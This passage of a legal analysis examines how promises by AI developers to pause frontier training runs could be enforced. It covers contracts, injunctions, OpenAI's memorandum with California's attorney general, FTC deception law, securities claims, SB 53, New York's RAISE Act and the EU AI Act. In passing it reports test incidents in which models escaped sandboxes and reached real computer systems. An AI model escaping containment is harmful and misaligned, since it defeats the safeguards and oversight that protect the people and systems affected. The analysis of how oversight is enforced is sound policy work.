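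Suppose Company A expects its model to reach the threshold in six weeks, but the isolated network will take four months to build and nobody has ordered the equipment. The testing institute can ask how the company intends to keep its promise. A dated plan to stop the run at the threshold would be a good answer, but a statement that management will "review the situation" might not be. The issue is whether the company will perform, so the institute doesn't have to show that anyone is likely to be hacked or injured.

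Fifteen state attorneys general made a similar demand of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that they called on the company to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the work was safe. They cited consumer protection and data privacy law. If OpenAI refused, they could investigate or sue under those laws, but not for breach of contract.

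If a developer repudiates its promise to pause, the promisee may end the contract and claim damages, but doing so also ends the promise. A promisee who wants the run stopped should instead keep the contract in force and ask a court to enforce it. The developer can usually withdraw its repudiation until the promisee has acted on it, so it may drop a threat to train past the threshold after hearing from the promisee's lawyers.

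### Promises to refrain, and clauses about irreparable harm

Judges find it easier to forbid an act than to supervise one. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing at one London theatre and nowhere else for the season. The English court would not make her sing, since it could hardly supervise a performance, but it forbade her to sing for a rival. American courts have long followed this approach, although they keep more discretion than English judges to refuse an order that would cause too much hardship.

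A court could more easily enforce a promise not to continue a training run than a promise to "maintain effective safeguards". An expert with access to the logs could tell whether the computers are still updating the model, whereas judging the safeguards would involve a judge in the design of networks and monitoring software, perhaps for years. A drafter who wants an enforceable commitment should therefore phrase the duty as a bar on training and make the safeguards the condition for lifting it. The court then has to check the safeguards only once, when the developer asks to resume.

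Commercial contracts often include a clause in which the parties agree that any breach would cause irreparable harm. Courts in Delaware, where many technology companies incorporate, give these clauses considerable weight. In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), one building-materials company had used another's confidential information to prepare a hostile takeover, breaching agreements that contained such a clause. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the clause was enough to establish irreparable harm and upheld an order blocking the bid for four months. Delaware judges have said that they may still question a clause that plainly does not fit the facts.

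Federal courts tend to give such clauses less weight. In *Dominion Video Satellite v. EchoStar Satellite* (2004), a federal appeals court overturned an injunction because the clause was only one piece of evidence of harm and could not prove it alone. A party that expects to need a quick halt would therefore do well to choose Delaware law and a Delaware court when it signs. The clause covers only one part of the test for an injunction, and the court must still consider the others.

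### Duties inside the company

Corporate law creates duties that do not depend on any agreement with outsiders. Some frontier developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters state a public purpose alongside profit. Under Delaware's statute, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit.

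The statute makes this duty hard to enforce, although it sounds as if it could require a pause. People who stand to gain from the public benefit have no claim on that ground. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing, which means stock worth $10 billion in a company worth $500 billion. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, holdings worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would greatly widen the group who could sue. Directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest would still win if a person of sound judgment could have approved their decision. A board that continued a risky run after reading a serious safety report would usually meet that standard.

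Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors and is designed to eventually give them a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order a training run to stop, but they can choose directors who can, and the company's policy gives them a limited role in safety decisions. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust makes a pause more likely if its trustees care about safety, but it does not give the public a right to one.

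### What OpenAI undertook in October 2025

OpenAI gave state officials something much closer to an enforceable promise. It wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation while its founding nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets, could have opposed the plan. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, and Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object.

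The memorandum looks like a contract, despite its title. Its operative part opens with "It is therefore agreed". Each side gave something, and Bonta recorded that he was relying on OpenAI's representations. The signatories confirmed that they had authority to bind their parties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot cancel it unilaterally, whereas a developer can rewrite its own safety framework.

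Three of the conditions bear on training. On safety and security issues, the directors of the public benefit corporation may consider only the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment". It can also require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee's power in almost the same words.

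The committee's express power to halt applies to releases, and neither text mentions halting a training run. Because "up to and including" normally introduces the most severe item in a range, OpenAI could argue that the committee may block a release or take milder measures, but cannot go further. But the committee's oversight expressly includes development, and a temporary pause in training might count as milder than keeping a finished model off the market.

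The committee's supporters have a better argument under a separate condition, which requires the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. If continuing an unsafe run is such an action, the committee could stop the run by refusing approval. Whether it is depends on the contract, which OpenAI had to send to Bonta. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Based on the public documents, the committee can certainly halt a release, but its power to halt training is only arguable.

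In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The California memorandum requires the public benefit corporation to publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use. Delaware's summary refers to the company "using the principles". An attorney general could try to argue that this language creates a duty, but the promise applies only when a rival is close to building artificial general intelligence, so it would not help with a dangerous training run at OpenAI itself.

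The memorandum also leaves OpenAI some room to alter the arrangement. The nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that it expects to be able to make them. However, OpenAI also stated that the committee "will continue to have" its power to require safety measures. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of stock, which its board may decide to give up.

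#### Who can enforce the undertakings

Bonta can take a dispute to the San Francisco court because he is a party to the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under Delaware law, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes those in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The nonprofit can presumably enforce its own contract with the public benefit corporation, and it can remove that company's directors. It is less likely to do so while most of the same people sit on both boards.

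Members of the public can only ask these officials to act. In a petition, the San Francisco Foundation cited *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) as the basis for the California attorney general's power to protect charitable assets. *Holt* also allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority, which suggests that a dissenting member of OpenAI's nonprofit board might have a claim, though a court would have to decide whether that rule applies to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal, which he had no duty to do.

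Commentators disagreed from the start about how effective the committee's powers would be. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Later testimony somewhat weakens Weissman's claim. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said under oath that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had held up others by requesting information. The group treats all of these as delayed releases. It found no public evidence that the committee had played any part in the decisions that preceded the July breach or had any staff of its own.

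In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment may make the committee more willing to test its authority over training, but it does not settle how far that authority extends.

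Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026, in the same San Francisco court but on a different legal basis. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one under each, and neither is for breach of contract. Bonta may have chosen these statutes because they allow civil penalties and cover unsafe testing regardless of whether "release" includes training.

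The memorandum might still help Bonta obtain information, and it is a better basis for requests than a press release. His office complained that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about its security incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to hold regular meetings and provide timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission. It is debatable whether that covers a detailed account of a failed sandbox.

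### Musk v. OpenAI and founding promises

Elon Musk tried to enforce an older promise. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he claimed its leaders had betrayed the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the public. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no such binding agreement existed, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

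The court never ruled on the merits of Musk's claims. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The appeal described in July in International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* is in a separate trade-secrets case brought by his company xAI.

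The result therefore leaves open whether a donor can enforce a charity's founding promises, and neither developers nor donors can cite it as proof either way. It does show that a donor can lose by suing too late. Claims for breach of charitable trust had a three-year limit, according to the Daily Journal, and Musk lost because the jury found that his injury occurred before that window began. The judge had earlier refused to throw the case out on the same ground because the two sides disputed when events had occurred, so both had to pay for a full trial.

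Safety commitments tend to weaken gradually, as a company revises a threshold one year and softens the wording the next. Someone with enforceable rights who waits for a decisive breach before suing may find that the limitation period began with an earlier change. In California, that period is four years for breach of a written contract, which is still short compared with the life of a policy that a company rewrites several times a year.

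### Company A under three versions of its promise

Company A has crossed its cyber threshold without the isolated network or the live monitoring in place, and it is continuing the training run. The promise is worded the same way in each version below.

A press statement does not create a contract, because readers gave nothing in exchange and had nothing to accept. A customer who can prove that it acted on the statement may have a claim under section 90. Its case is stronger than the township's case against General Motors because the statement has a precise trigger. The likely remedy is compensation for the customer's costs. A neighbour, a software host or a worried citizen who cannot prove that they acted on the statement has no contract claim, and would have to turn to consumer law or ask a public official to act.

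With a signed agreement, the testing institute has a strong case. Company A is already in breach because it promised not to train past the threshold and has done so. The institute doesn't need to argue repudiation, although a demand for assurance some weeks earlier might have avoided the dispute. It can ask a court to forbid further training until the safeguards are in place. Its case is strongest if the agreement names a Delaware court and contains a clause on irreparable harm, and weakest if the agreement is labeled non-binding or lets Company A change the threshold on its own. Outsiders still depend on the institute being willing to sue.

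If Company A gave its undertaking to an attorney general, it made the promise to a public official whose job is to protect the people at risk, and who gave up an objection in return. If it followed OpenAI's example, it also accepted a court's jurisdiction in advance and cannot withdraw from the undertaking without the official's consent. The attorney general would have a strong claim because Company A's undertaking specifically mentions training. If it used OpenAI's wording instead, the attorney general could stop the finished model from reaching customers, but would have to litigate the meaning of "approval right" to stop the training run. Even if the wording were perfect, the attorney general may decide not to sue, because the office lacks staff or because the company employs thousands of people in the state, and a citizen generally cannot force them to.

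## Treating a broken safety promise as deception

Unlike a contract claim, a deception claim doesn't require that the company owed its promise to someone. If a developer tells the public that it trains its models with certain safeguards and it doesn't, a regulator can act on behalf of everyone who might have believed the statement.

The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and most also let customers sue. In California, a customer must have lost money or property because of the misleading statement, though under *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buying something because of a false label counts as such a loss. California has passed a separate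 ban on false safety statements by frontier developers.

### What counts as deception

Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception. The company must have made a representation, which can be a statement, an implication or an omission. The representation must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

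A safety framework can probably count as a representation even though few customers read it. The FTC has long treated privacy policies as representations, and few people read those. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike had answered criticism of its overseas factories with press releases and letters. The California Supreme Court held that the state's false advertising laws could apply to what a company tells potential buyers about its own working practices. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

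Materiality could be harder to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company may try to rebut that presumption. A bank that gives a developer's agents access to its systems would probably care whether the developer monitors them in training, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. The poll shows widespread worry, but not that a pledge about training affects which product people buy.

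Whether a safety statement is deceptive depends largely on its wording. "We run every agent in training on an isolated network" is a factual claim that anyone with access to the network can check. "We take safety extremely seriously" is too vague to be false, which lawyers call puffery. "We will pause training if a model crosses this threshold" is a promise about the future, and breaking it does not by itself make it a lie. The promise was deceptive from the start if the company never meant to keep it or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could. A sincere promise can also become deceptive later if management abandons the plan but leaves the promise on the website.

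Anthropic's removal of its pause clause in February 2026 is difficult to attack as deception because the company published the new version and explained the change. A claimant would need evidence that Anthropic stopped following the clause while still telling people it applied.

### What the FTC can ask a court to do

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge and obtain an order to stop the practice. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC can also go straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the Act when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, the court considers the FTC's chance of success and weighs the public and private interests. Most courts do not require the agency to prove irreparable harm.

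These words cover some future violations, but not every possible one. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the agency sued a drug company over conduct that had ended almost five years earlier. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because a past violation and a vague chance of another were not enough.

Under Section 13(b), the violation that must be under way or about to happen is the deception, so the FTC can act before an accident without showing that a model is about to attack anyone. But because the violation is the deception, a court can end it without stopping the model.

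The FTC lost a different power in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds or the surrender of profits. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay about $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process that starts with an administrative case. *AMG* does not prevent a pause, because a court would order one through an injunction. But a first-time offender that quickly withdraws a false claim may pay the FTC nothing. State laws partly fill this gap. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, even if the company has never been under an order.

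### Orders to delete models

The FTC has made several companies destroy AI models or algorithms, and advocates of a pause sometimes point to three of those cases.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The FTC alleged that the company also used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not consented, and the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos.

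WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had violated federal children's privacy law by collecting their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. In 2022 the company agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC called this unfair rather than deceptive. Under the 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and it could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

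These cases do not show that the FTC could stop a future training run. In each one, the company had built its model or algorithm from images or data it obtained or used unlawfully, and deletion removed what it had made from them. That differs from training on lawful data without promised safeguards. Everalbum and WW could also start again immediately with properly collected data. Rite Aid's five-year ban comes closest to a pause, but it followed years of injury to identifiable shoppers. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed these terms on a company that contested them.

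### The FTC's inquiry of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported the next day that the agency had not said whether it had found a violation or what action might follow.

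On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, subpoenas that an agency can issue before deciding whether to sue. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that it intends to compare the companies' statements with their conduct, as it would to build a deception case. It also plans to compel top executives to testify about their products, and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. The executives would probably testify to the FTC, which takes testimony in its own investigations, although CBS News reported that they could testify before Congress. On the same day, a group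 of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

The inquiry could produce evidence that outsiders lack, because a civil investigative demand can require a company to hand over internal test results and managers' messages about them. It is much less likely to lead to a request for a halt to training. According to Curi, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe systems, but that view does not address training. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development.

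### Safety statements to investors

When a developer sells shares to the public, investors can sue it for damages over its safety statements. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

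Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. Buyers do not have to prove that the company knew about it. For statements made elsewhere or later, investors mostly rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and must prove that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly and that the statement caused their loss.

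In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements if they attach meaningful warnings or did not actually know that the statement was false. The protection expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use it to defend its prospectus. Anthropic can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings may keep a prediction from being misleading.

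#### Pausing in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights, and that it had paused higher-risk RL environments (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026, relaying Reuters). It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. These statements describe past conduct and commercial risk, and Anthropic does not promise in any of them to stop a future run.

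Other passages are even less like a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic cautions that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risk (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also concedes that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) mentions the company's "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, but that phrase is too general for a court to test.

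An investor would have a stronger case over a specific factual statement that turned out to be untrue. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company over reports that described security problems as mere possibilities when the company already knew of one. Anthropic reduced its risk of a similar suit by disclosing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the company's judgements about whether a model is safe enough to release, which are harder to challenge because they are opinions. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company does not hold it, or leaves out facts that undermine its apparent basis.

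On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei went further than the prospectus. In a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he stated "unequivocally" that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as the company needs to be confident that they are safe. An ordinary reader might well take this as a promise to pause, though it can be reconciled with Mowshowitz's reading, since holding back one's own model until it seems safe is different from slowing the whole frontier.

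The message is not part of the registration statement, so an investor would have to sue under section 10(b) and prove knowledge or recklessness. It is unclear whether the protection for forward-looking statements applies. A claimant would argue that it doesn't, because Anthropic sent the message on the first day of trading, having priced the offering the night before, and so made the statement in connection with the offering. The promise depends on Anthropic's own confidence. It would be false if managers privately lacked that confidence and continued anyway, but not merely because outside experts disagreed.

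#### What investors could win

Investors who won would receive money. Section 11 damages are based on the price paid, up to the offer price, minus the value of the shares at the time of the suit. If the shares fell to $60, an investor who had paid $83 could claim up to $23 a share. An investor who bought when trading opened at $111.50 would have no section 11 damages if the shares fell to $90.

Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). People who bought on the exchange may find this difficult because Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

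Public shareholders also cannot force a pause by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders can still bring the Delaware claim over the directors' balancing duty if they together hold enough stock, which was about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Investors may also have an interest in avoiding a pause. A shareholder is at least as likely to complain that Anthropic understated the cost of pausing as to complain that it failed to pause, and a company is in a stronger legal position if it has warned that it may or may not pause.

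### Withdrawing the promise

The usual order in a deception case requires the company to stop making the misleading statement. A developer can comply by deleting a paragraph from its website. This ends the deception, but the training run continues. Strict enforcement might even lead other developers to promise less.

Defenders of deception law can reply that an order may also cover the conduct behind the statement. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court gave the agency wide discretion over remedies, as long as the remedy is reasonably related to the unlawful practice. The FTC has used that discretion in many data security cases. In 2002, it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, its sign-in service. The FTC did not allege a break-in, but Microsoft agreed both to stop the false claims and to run a full security programme with regular outside assessments.

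Microsoft settled, but Orkin, a pest-control company, fought its case and lost. It had promised more than 200,000 customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they kept their contracts, then raised the fee. The FTC found this unfair and ordered Orkin to restore the old fees, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1988. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. Both cases suggest that a company cannot always escape a promise by rewriting it after people have acted on it.

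The reply is good, but it does not fully support a pause. Orkin's customers had signed contracts and lost a measurable amount of money, and Gateway's promise concerned particular people's data. A pledge about training has neither feature unless a customer bought because of it. To prove unfairness, the FTC must also show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC would then have to predict harm, which the deception claim did not require.

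The order must also be precise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it did not tell the company what to do. If a commitment names its safeguards, the FTC could copy them into the order. No order in these cases stopped a company from developing a product until it had the safeguards in place, so such an order would be new.

### Company A's statement and its conduct

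Company A made an express and specific representation. If it signed the commitment sincerely, it deceived nobody that day. That changed when it carried on without the isolated network or the monitoring after learning that its model had crossed the threshold. As long as the commitment remains on its website, readers will reasonably believe that Company A is following it. Business customers whose systems its agents can enter would probably find that important. The FTC would have a strong deception case even without evidence about whether or when the model will hurt someone.

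Company A could respond by withdrawing the commitment that afternoon and telling its customers why. It might still owe money to those who bought in the meantime, mostly under state law, but the deception would end. Withdrawal would also alert customers, journalists and other regulators to the missing safeguards, so some managers might prefer a two-week pause.

If the FTC acted before the withdrawal, it could ask for an order requiring the network and the monitoring on any run past the threshold. The order would be closely tied to the false statement, because it would require exactly what Company A had claimed to do. The run would have to stop until the engineers had both in place. A judge might accept this after a full hearing, particularly if Company A had known for weeks that its statement was untrue. At the preliminary stage, the judge would more likely order a correction and let the run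 continue. The FTC could press for more by adding an unfairness claim, but that claim depends on likely injury, and no expert can say whether the agents will injure anybody.

Investors could sue under section 11 if Company A had also sold shares with a prospectus that repeated the commitment, and the unsafe run was already under way when the registration statement took effect. If the run began a month later, the prospectus was true at the time, and investors would have to prove that the company later made a false statement and knew it was false. The internal test result would supply much of the proof of knowledge, but the court would still award damages rather than stop the training run.

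## Laws that give safety frameworks force, and powers to order a halt

A developer accused of deception can remove its promise from its website, but it has less freedom where a statute requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws make it much clearer who may enforce a framework, but most of the penalties are fines, which a company can pay while it continues training.

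### California's duty to follow a published framework

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty applies to a company if its group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year and it has either trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or started a run in which it intends to use that many. A company can therefore come under the law before its first large run has finished. Computing used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

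Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition covers risks from developing a model as well as releasing it, and the harm need not be imminent.

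The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models. It must explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The list doesn't require the company to say when it would stop training, but if a company includes such a rule, breaking it violates state law. OpenAI's requirement of safeguards during development for Critical models is an example. The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord have force under SB 53 only if a company writes them into its framework.

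A company may still weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model had just crossed a threshold might argue that it changed the rule that morning and has 30 days to tell the public. The attorney general could reply that the law requires compliance with a published framework, so the old version applies until the new one is published. The statute doesn't say which is right, but the attorney general's argument seems stronger, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by claiming afterward that it had already changed the rule.

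Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. SB 53 doesn't say whether each day of a forbidden run is a separate violation. If the whole run is one violation, the largest possible fine is about a thousandth of one per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

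The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. An honest and reasonable mistake is a defence. Staff who assess or manage serious safety risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Their reports could matter more than the fine, because outsiders will seldom know that a model has crossed a threshold during training.

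### From a fine to an injunction

SB 53 gives nobody an express power to halt a training run. A developer could argue that the Legislature left this power out on purpose, because the whistleblower provisions allow a court to grant an injunction where there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, while the framework provisions mention only a civil penalty. Legislators had also seen a stronger approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down fully before they began training it.

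California's attorney general might be able to use the state's unfair competition law together with SB 53 to seek an order requiring a developer to follow its own framework, including any rule against training without safeguards. The unfair competition law, one of the statutes behind his November lawsuit against OpenAI, prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of another statute can support a claim. Under that law, a court may forbid a practice that a company has begun or only proposes to begin. The duties SB 53 imposes are cumulative and do not limit remedies under existing law.

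This argument is promising, although no court has ruled on it. Remedies under the unfair competition law are also usually cumulative, and a $1 million penalty alone would do little to deter a large developer. A judge could still refuse the order or limit it to disclosure. The argument works only if the framework contains a rule about training, because a court that orders a company to follow its framework cannot add new commitments to it.

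### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the Legislature on amendments, which followed in March 2026 and removed the ban. Even the original version would not have stopped a training run, because its definition of deployment excluded using a model to train or evaluate it.

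New York's final act closely follows California's. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, an older statute may allow an injunction. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. That section might not cover a developer that ran one short experiment without its promised safeguards, but a developer that continued for weeks after a warning would find it harder to argue that the breach was isolated.

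The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), written for a federal bill, lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York acts as a "closely related" statute on frontier safety. The federal bill would displace state rules of this kind on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These duties do not themselves authorise a halt. To stop a run in Illinois, the attorney general would need an express power or another law, such as the state's consumer fraud act, which allows injunctions against deceptive and unfair practices.

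Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check developers' work. Senator Jerry McNerney's original draft of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. The version of AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet independence standards. An auditor working under such rules could report its findings or refuse to certify a developer, but neither version gave it authority to stop a training run.

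### The EU rule on proceeding

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks the company must assess include those arising from the model's development.

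In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. Each signatory writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding.

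This duty comes closer to a promise to pause than anything the American statutes require. It arises when risk is unacceptable, so nobody has to show that harm is imminent. Its weakness, shared with the voluntary frameworks, is that the company chooses and applies the criteria. However, the Commission can examine both the criteria and how the company applies them, and a company that set its criteria absurdly high would have trouble showing that it had managed risk as Article 55 requires.

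A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the act, but signing does not make the code a contract or a regulation. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

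Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 93 allows it to ask a company for three kinds of action:

- to comply with its basic duties as a provider of a general-purpose model;
- to reduce a systemic risk, if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The act calls these "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

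None of the three expressly covers stopping a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause is a way to reduce systemic risk, particularly when the danger comes from agents acting during RL. The company would answer that the most severe measures listed in the article all concern the market. A narrow request, such as no further RL until live monitoring is working, would have the best chance because it is easy to describe as a safeguard.

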